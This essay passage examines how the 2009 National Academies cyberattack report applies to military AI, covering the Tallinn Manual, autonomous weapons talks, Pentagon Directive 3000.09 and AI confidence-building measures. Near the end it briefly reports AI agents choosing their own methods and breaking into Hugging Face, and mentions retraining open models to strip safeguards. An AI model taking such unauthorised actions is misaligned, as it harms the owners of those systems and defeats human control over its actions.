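Duncan Hollis, also a law professor, accepted the aims of the law of armed conflict but argued against extending it to cyberattack, partly because the old terms fit poorly. For example, an attack on a stock exchange may do great economic damage without killing anyone or breaking anything. Hollis also pointed to Article 41 of the UN Charter, which lists interrupting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication" among measures that do not involve armed force. Read literally, this suggests that cutting a country off from the Internet is not force. But the article concerns measures ordered by the Security Council, so it is a weak guide to a state acting alone.

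The committee thought that serious interference with a country's infrastructure could be an armed attack even if it caused no immediate physical damage, although the traditional emphasis is on death, injury and destruction. Closing Zendia's stock exchanges for a few hours would probably not qualify, but closing them for weeks would "surely" be at least a use of force. The committee did not say how long a closure would have to last to cross the threshold.

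Slow damage is even harder to classify. A new index at the Vancouver stock exchange began accumulating rounding errors in 1982, and 22 months later it stood at about 525 when it should have been about 1,010. An attacker could corrupt trading data just as gradually, and no single day's damage would look like an attack.

Existing law does not judge economic harm by effects alone. Sanctions can kill many people without counting as a use of force, but a blockade with similar results can count as an armed attack. The committee explained that countries imposing sanctions only refuse to trade themselves, while a blockade stops everyone else from trading too. A cyberattack that cuts off Zendia's online commerce resembles a blockade in this respect, but it could also enforce UN sanctions. The effects-based test cannot settle which comparison to use, because the effects may be identical.

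Hollis's other, stronger objection concerns attackers who are not states. On this reading, even a very destructive cyberattack by terrorists is not an armed attack if no state sponsored it. The victim would have to rely on the country where the terrorists are based to stop them, and could act there itself only if that country was unable or unwilling to do so.

The committee agreed that the law assumes wars between states and leaves a grey area between armed conflict and crime. But it noted that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United States had held states responsible for terrorists they harboured, and that the Security Council had agreed with this position. The most awkward case was a host government that cooperated slowly and grudgingly. Its help might be too little to stop the attacks but enough to turn world opinion against an American response.

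Hollis concluded that states needed a new legal framework. The committee agreed with much of this diagnosis, and in one of its findings called the framework for American cyberattacks "ill-formed, undeveloped, and highly uncertain". But it still thought the old principles were a reasonable place to start. It also thought any new rule would face a difficulty, because a broad definition of force might help protect American networks but would also prohibit most of the cyberattacks the United States might want to carry out before a war.

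### Principles short of war

The rules on how to fight apply only during an armed conflict. In its overview, the National Academies committee described the law for military operations short of armed conflict as "poorly developed at best". A secret peacetime attack on a power grid might therefore face fewer detailed rules on protecting civilians than the same attack in wartime. In Recommendation 7, the committee asks American policy makers to apply the moral principles behind necessity, proportionality and distinction outside armed conflict too. It had in mind covert action, and periods of tension in which commanders prepare for a possible war.

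This advice is sensible but hard to follow literally. Proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, but in peacetime there may be no military advantage, and there is no enemy war effort that could make a power station a lawful target. A strict reading would rule out most covert attacks on civilian systems, while a loose one would let officials substitute any policy goal for military advantage. The August 2026 programme for private companies avoids this comparison because its limit on death and serious injury applies regardless of the expected gain.

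### What governments have accepted since

Governments have largely adopted the committee's general position. In 2013, a UN expert group agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies in cyberspace. The US Department of Defense's *Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of its law of war manual, quotes an earlier Pentagon report that takes much the same position as the committee: long-standing norms apply, but the unusual features of cyberspace may require clarification.

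In 2012 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, cited a case like Schmitt's, a plane crash caused by disabling air traffic control, as an example of force. He also said that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force, which removes the gap the committee had left between force and armed attack. Many other governments keep the two thresholds separate.

The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013) was the most detailed attempt to work out how the old principles apply to cyberattack. A NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia brought together about twenty experts to write it under Schmitt's direction, but it is not an official statement by NATO or any government. To judge whether a cyber operation counts as force, the manual compares its scale and effects with those of other operations that do. The experts kept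 most of Schmitt's criteria, but asked how far a state was involved instead of whether it had accepted responsibility, which avoids rewarding states for denial. A second edition in 2017 extended the work to peacetime operations.

The experts agreed that the Stuxnet attack on Iran was a use of force, but not on whether it was an armed attack. They also disagreed on whether crashing a major stock market would be an armed attack, because some did not think financial loss was the right kind of damage. Twenty people chosen for their knowledge of this law were therefore unable to settle much the same question as the committee. That supports Hollis's complaint about translation, at least for economic harm.

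Governments also disagree about economic harm and about what counts as an "attack" during a war. The definition of an attack matters because many of the rules protecting civilians apply only to attacks. France said in 2019 that an operation is an attack if it stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily. Israel said in 2020 that physical damage is necessary. On the Israeli view, an operation that wipes a civilian database but causes no physical damage may not be subject to the rule of proportionality.

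Much of what armed forces do online during a war falls below the threshold of attack, and American military lawyers have little guidance on these operations. *US Military Legal Doctrine and the Emerging Wartime Cyber Environment* urges the United States to state clear, current views on the threshold and on neglected older rules about destroying and seizing property.

UN members agreed in July 2025 to set up a permanent forum on security in cyberspace, but they have not settled whether existing law is enough. Russia has long wanted a new treaty, while the United States and its allies prefer to clarify existing law.

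### The same choice for autonomous weapons

States face the same three options with autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them. In 2019 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons accepted that existing humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons, but they still disagree about whether that law is enough.

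The effects-based test is less help with AI weapons. It would treat a missile aimed by a soldier and one aimed by software alike if they killed the same people, but many supporters of a treaty object to software making the decision, whatever the effects. Existing law offers them some support, since distinction and proportionality require judgments before an attack, and commanders are responsible for those judgments. But the law does not specify how much of the judgment a commander may leave to a machine.

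The US Defense Department addresses this question in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive adds no new international law. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each target. It also requires realistic testing and a legal review. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development begins, and again before the armed forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this approval, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against missile attack, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need.

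The department thus assumes that existing law is sufficient and uses its own procedures to work out what that law requires. This is close to the committee's approach. Its advantage is that engineers and lawyers examine a particular weapon rather than autonomous weapons in general, but the department is judging its own weapons under rules it can rewrite.

The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so a military hacking agent would not need the senior approval that an armed drone might. The definition of an autonomous weapon is in dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions without replacing them.

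Most governments want new international law. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October 2026. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had just proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft in 2027. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva that November. By the halfway point, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement, as reported in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

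The convention, however, works by consensus and has 128 parties. They could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. On 21 November, after Russian objections, they settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, treats this as a failure. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) is more hopeful, but describes both Russia and the United States as reluctant to accept a binding agreement.

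Both descriptions are fair. States will now draft rules for these weapons instead of only discussing them, but any one of the 128 can still block the result. Russia's position is hard to explain by legal principle alone, since it wants a new treaty for cyberspace but resists one for autonomous weapons. The United States has been more consistent, preferring existing law in both cases. It also has some of the most advanced weapons of both kinds, so it has more to lose from new restrictions.

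## Who has applied this approach to military AI, and does it fit?

No published work appears to adopt the 2009 report by name as a model for AI policy. In cyber policy, by contrast, another committee copied sections of three of its chapters into a 2010 National Academies letter report on deterring cyberattacks, written for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. For military AI, the closest link is a 2014 study that cites the report and shares an editor with it. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, Ashley Deeks, and the participants in a 2023 workshop have asked many of the same questions about AI, but their work is better described as parallel to the report than as based on it.

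### Robots and cyber weapons in one framework

In 2010 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds experimental military technology, asked the National Academies how officials should think through the ethical, legal and social issues raised by such research. Herbert Lin, who had directed the 2009 study, co-edited the resulting National Research Council report, *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014). It covers technologies that are cheap compared with nuclear weapons, so poorer countries, armed groups and even individuals can get them. Its main examples include autonomous robots and cyber weapons.

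The committee acknowledged that its discussion of cyber weapons "borrows liberally" from the 2009 report. Its discussion of robots relied mainly on philosophers and roboticists who had written about armed drones. It examined both kinds of weapon under similar headings, including international law, the effect on military organisations and the reactions of adversaries.

The law of armed conflict works largely by holding individuals to account, and nobody can punish a machine. If a robot kills civilians unlawfully, its operator, the commander who ordered its use and the engineers who programmed it may all have contributed. Armed forces normally presume that whoever decided to use a weapon is responsible for the result, unless the weapon had a flaw that person could not have known about. The National Research Council committee asked whether nobody might be responsible, and left the question open.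 With AI, the exception for hidden flaws could excuse a great deal because, as the committee observed, no individual understands the whole of a complex program, and testing can reveal flaws but cannot prove that there are none.

Distinction also poses a different problem for each weapon. The planner of a cyberattack may not know whether a computer is military. An autonomous robot may have its target in plain view, but its software has to interpret the camera images and assess whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. The committee also gave reasons for optimism, noting that a drone can watch a target for much longer than a pilot could and that an operator who is in no danger will not shoot out of fear.

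Some analysts cited by the 2009 committee thought leaders would go to war more readily if their own troops were safe, and the committee had the same worry about cyberattack. A drone flown by remote control protects its crew as well as an autonomous one does, so the argument is not really about autonomy. Unmanned weapons may also make leaders less ready to go to war. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board.

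The 2014 National Research Council committee recommended that agencies screen every proposed research project, including classified ones, before funding it. Agencies would also consider how the United States would interpret an adversary's intentions if the adversary developed the same technology, and whether the country would lose more from facing the weapon than it gained from having it first. The committee noted that American use of drones in Afghanistan and Iraq had already led dozens of countries to develop their own. Early screening fills a gap left by the 2009 committee, which had allowed acquisition to proceed ahead of policy. But the framework is a list of questions, and an agency can answer them all without changing its plans.

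### Parallel work on AI

Allen and Chan wrote the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* in 2017 for the head of the American intelligence agencies' research arm. They drew lessons for AI from nuclear technology, aerospace, cyber capabilities and biotechnology. They called for wargames and funded research, as the 2009 committee did in recommendations 11 and 12, but for somewhat different purposes.

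The National Academies report proposed wargames with serving officials and a gamemaster who knew what was technically possible, to explore what deters attackers and how a cyberconflict grows. Allen and Chan wanted the Defense Department to use wargames to identify disruptive military innovations, which is closer to looking for the next weapon. The 2009 committee also asked foundations as well as government funders to support research at universities and think tanks. Much of the serious thinking about cyberattack had come from the Defense Department, which had classified a lot of it. Allen and Chan asked that same department to pay for long-term strategic studies of AI, which it has the money to do, although it has an interest in the conclusions.

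In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Deeks comes closest to the 2009 committee's argument about secrecy. The book describes national security AI as one closed box inside another. According to Lawfare's summary, the outer box is official secrecy and the inner one is the AI system, whose decisions can be opaque even to its creators. A member of Congress with the right clearance could in principle learn exactly what a cyber weapon did and why, but if a neural network has selected a target, the officials giving the briefing may not know the reason.

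Deeks wants Congress to pass a statute restricting high-risk uses of national security AI. According to a review in Lawfare, the executive would report on these uses much as it reports on covert action and risky cyber operations, and would notify Congress of certain decisions, much as under the War Powers Resolution. The statute would also ban AI from nuclear command and control and create a joint congressional committee on AI. The existing rules on cyber operations largely met recommendation 5 of the 2009 report, so the proposal would extend one of the report's clearer successes to AI. It would give a few legislators a view past government secrecy (the outer box), but it would do less about the opacity of the AI itself (the inner box), because officials cannot report what they do not understand.

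Deeks (2023) expects less from international law. In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, Deeks calls approaches based on nuclear weapons "deeply flawed" and predicts that rules for AI will develop more like those for hostile cyber operations, through steps taken by individual states and small groups of states. In a lecture reported by Carnegie Mellon University in 2026, Deeks was still sceptical of international agreements because limits on AI would be hard to enforce. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which any participating state can block, have so far given little reason to doubt that scepticism.

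*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) sets out proposals from a 2023 workshop organised by OpenAI and a security research group at Berkeley. The participants looked for steps that governments and companies could take without a treaty. Confidence-building measures make rivals more predictable to each other, as hotlines and observers at military exercises did in the Cold War. For AI, the participants suggested hotlines, shared reports of incidents, published documents on what a model can and cannot do, labels for AI-generated content, and joint tests and exercises.

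They were worried about the kinds of accident and misunderstanding that Lin had described in cyberconflict. One of their examples is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system at first misidentified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly concluded that it was civilian, but he trusted Aegis more than his own judgment and did not speak up. The Navy's inquiry instead found that the crew had misread largely accurate data. On either account, an outsider would have struggled to tell whether the mistake was human or mechanical.

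Shoker and colleagues acknowledge the limits of these measures. A hotline only works if someone answers, and the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. A rival cannot easily check whether a document describes a model accurately, and the model's owner may have reasons to exaggerate or understate its abilities. The participants also left open what should count as an incident. They excluded cyber risks because they thought the topic deserved its own forum, so they did not discuss the area where AI and the 2009 report overlap most.

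### How to handle an analogy

Applying the 2009 report to AI means arguing by analogy, and the report contains a good example of how to do this. In Chapter 8, the National Academies committee compared cyberattack with nuclear, space, biological and non-lethal weapons. It asked questions about cyberattack that had been asked about the older weapons, but did not assume that the answers would be the same.

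Nuclear and cyber weapons both favour the attacker. Nuclear powers responded by threatening to retaliate, which was credible because they could expect to know who had attacked. Satellites track missile launches, the residue of an explosion may reveal which country made the bomb, and governments tightly control their warheads. None of this is true of cyberattacks, so the attacker's advantage does not lead to the same strategy. Nuclear weapons also have a clear threshold, because nobody could regard using even one as trivial, whereas criminals and hackers carry out cyberattacks all the time.

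The other, shorter comparisons are with biological viruses and attacks on satellites. Computer viruses, like biological ones, can spread on their own and infect the country that released them. An attack on a satellite would almost certainly kill nobody, but the satellite's owner would regard it as a major provocation. The same may be true of a cyberattack.

The most instructive comparison is with Tasers. After a sheriff's office in Orange County, Florida, gave them to all its patrol officers, the number of people killed by the police fell dramatically. But officers used force far more often, including in situations they might previously have resolved by talking. The committee feared that leaders would be similarly tempted by cyber weapons. One police force is weak evidence about governments, especially as governments have to consider retaliation, but the case shows that a study of a supposedly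 safer weapon should measure how often people use it as well as how much harm each use does.

Perkovich and Levite later collected many more comparisons of this kind in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (2017). *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, surveys 55 analogies for AI and warns against using any of them unreflectively, because an analogy can determine which policies seem natural before anyone has argued for them. For example, comparing AI to a nuclear weapon makes a treaty with inspectors seem the obvious remedy, while comparing it to a cyber weapon may make voluntary norms and briefings to Congress seem enough.

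AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives three reasons for rejecting the nuclear comparison: AI has a much wider range of uses, nobody can keep others from obtaining its ingredients, and its strategic impact is a matter of degree. The cyber comparison avoids the last two objections, at least in part, but not the first, because cyber weapons have few peaceful uses beyond testing defences, while most AI has nothing to do with weapons.

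### Do the four properties hold?

Military AI includes systems that have little in common. The four properties of cyber weapons hold to different degrees for AI that hacks, for autonomous drones and for AI that advises commanders:

| Property of cyber weapons | AI that hacks | Autonomous drones | AI that advises commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can deny an attack | Yes, unless a supplier has logs | Partly | Not directly relevant |
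| Results are uncertain | Yes, more than before | Mainly in what they hit | Yes |
| Speed and scale vary enormously | Yes | Range and numbers set limits | Depends on the forces it serves |
| Anyone can get them | Increasingly | Simple ones | The model, but not the military data |

AI that hacks fits best, because it is a cyber weapon with a different operator. The main exception is the supplier's logs.

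Drone attacks are harder to deny than cyberattacks because drones leave wreckage. After drones and missiles hit Saudi oil facilities in September 2019, investigators linked the debris to Iran. But the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed the attack and Iran denied any part in it, so knowing who had made the weapons did not settle who had launched them. Autonomy also lets a government deny that a machine chose the target. In 2021 UN experts described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon. Shoker and colleagues cite the considerable controversy over that description as a sign of how hard it is for outsiders to understand what people and machines have each done.

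A drone's explosive does much the same damage every time, so the uncertainty is mostly about what it will hit. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions, and that they use models developed for civilian purposes. A drone also has a limited range and cannot copy itself, so it cannot spread as far as a computer virus. But autonomous drones do not each need a skilled pilot, which makes large attacks easier to mount.

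The approach fits AI that advises commanders least well. Such AI carries out no attack itself, so there is no attack to trace to it, and the enemy may never learn it was used. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender, although they knew it was wrong in roughly a tenth of cases. The Israeli army said the system was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If the magazine was right, a person approved each strike but the software largely made the decision, which the 2009 committee's effects-based test would not reveal.

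These systems also differ in who benefits from them. The National Academies committee thought that cyber weapons appealed to weaker states and groups as equalisers, and cheap drones appeal to them for the same reason. An AI adviser probably helps stronger states more, because although anyone can rent or download a language model, it is much more useful to an army that can connect it to satellites, intelligence reports and secure networks.

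### Costs, companies and surprises

The 2009 committee expected cyber weapons to be cheap enough for a later government to cancel easily, but leading AI models are expensive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train, and later leading models have cost more. Companies pay most of this and hope to recover it from civilian customers, so Congress could not stop the work by cutting the defence budget.

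Copying a model costs almost nothing. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, which can make it harder for rivals to train leading models. But Shoker and colleagues doubt that hardware controls can prevent misuse when open alternatives are widely available. An arms-control policy for AI therefore has to address a few very expensive projects as well as software that is already widely available.

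The 2009 committee assumed that the government would control its own cyber weapons, but private companies that own AI can set conditions on its military use. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used the company's AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In February 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

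A more serious dispute came in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes and Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for untrustworthy suppliers, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time.

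A supplier's refusal can restrain the government where the law does not, but only until another supplier accepts the terms, and the companies are also unelected. However, this dispute was public, and Americans learned more from it about what their government wanted to do with AI than they had known in 2009 about its plans for cyberattack.

AI also differs from earlier cyber weapons in how it can go wrong. The uncertainty that concerned the 2009 committee was mostly about the target. A conventional cyber weapon may hit the wrong computer, but it follows instructions that people wrote. A trained model has no such instructions for engineers to read, and an agent chooses many of its own methods, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

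In the 2009 report's eighth chapter, the nearest thing to an AI weapon that surprises its users by choosing its own methods is a virus that comes back to infect its sender, but that virus is only copying itself as its author intended. Human soldiers are a closer comparison, since they also choose their methods and sometimes surprise their commanders. A court can hold a commander responsible for crimes that he or she should have known about and failed to prevent. It can also put the soldier on trial, which it can't do with a machine.
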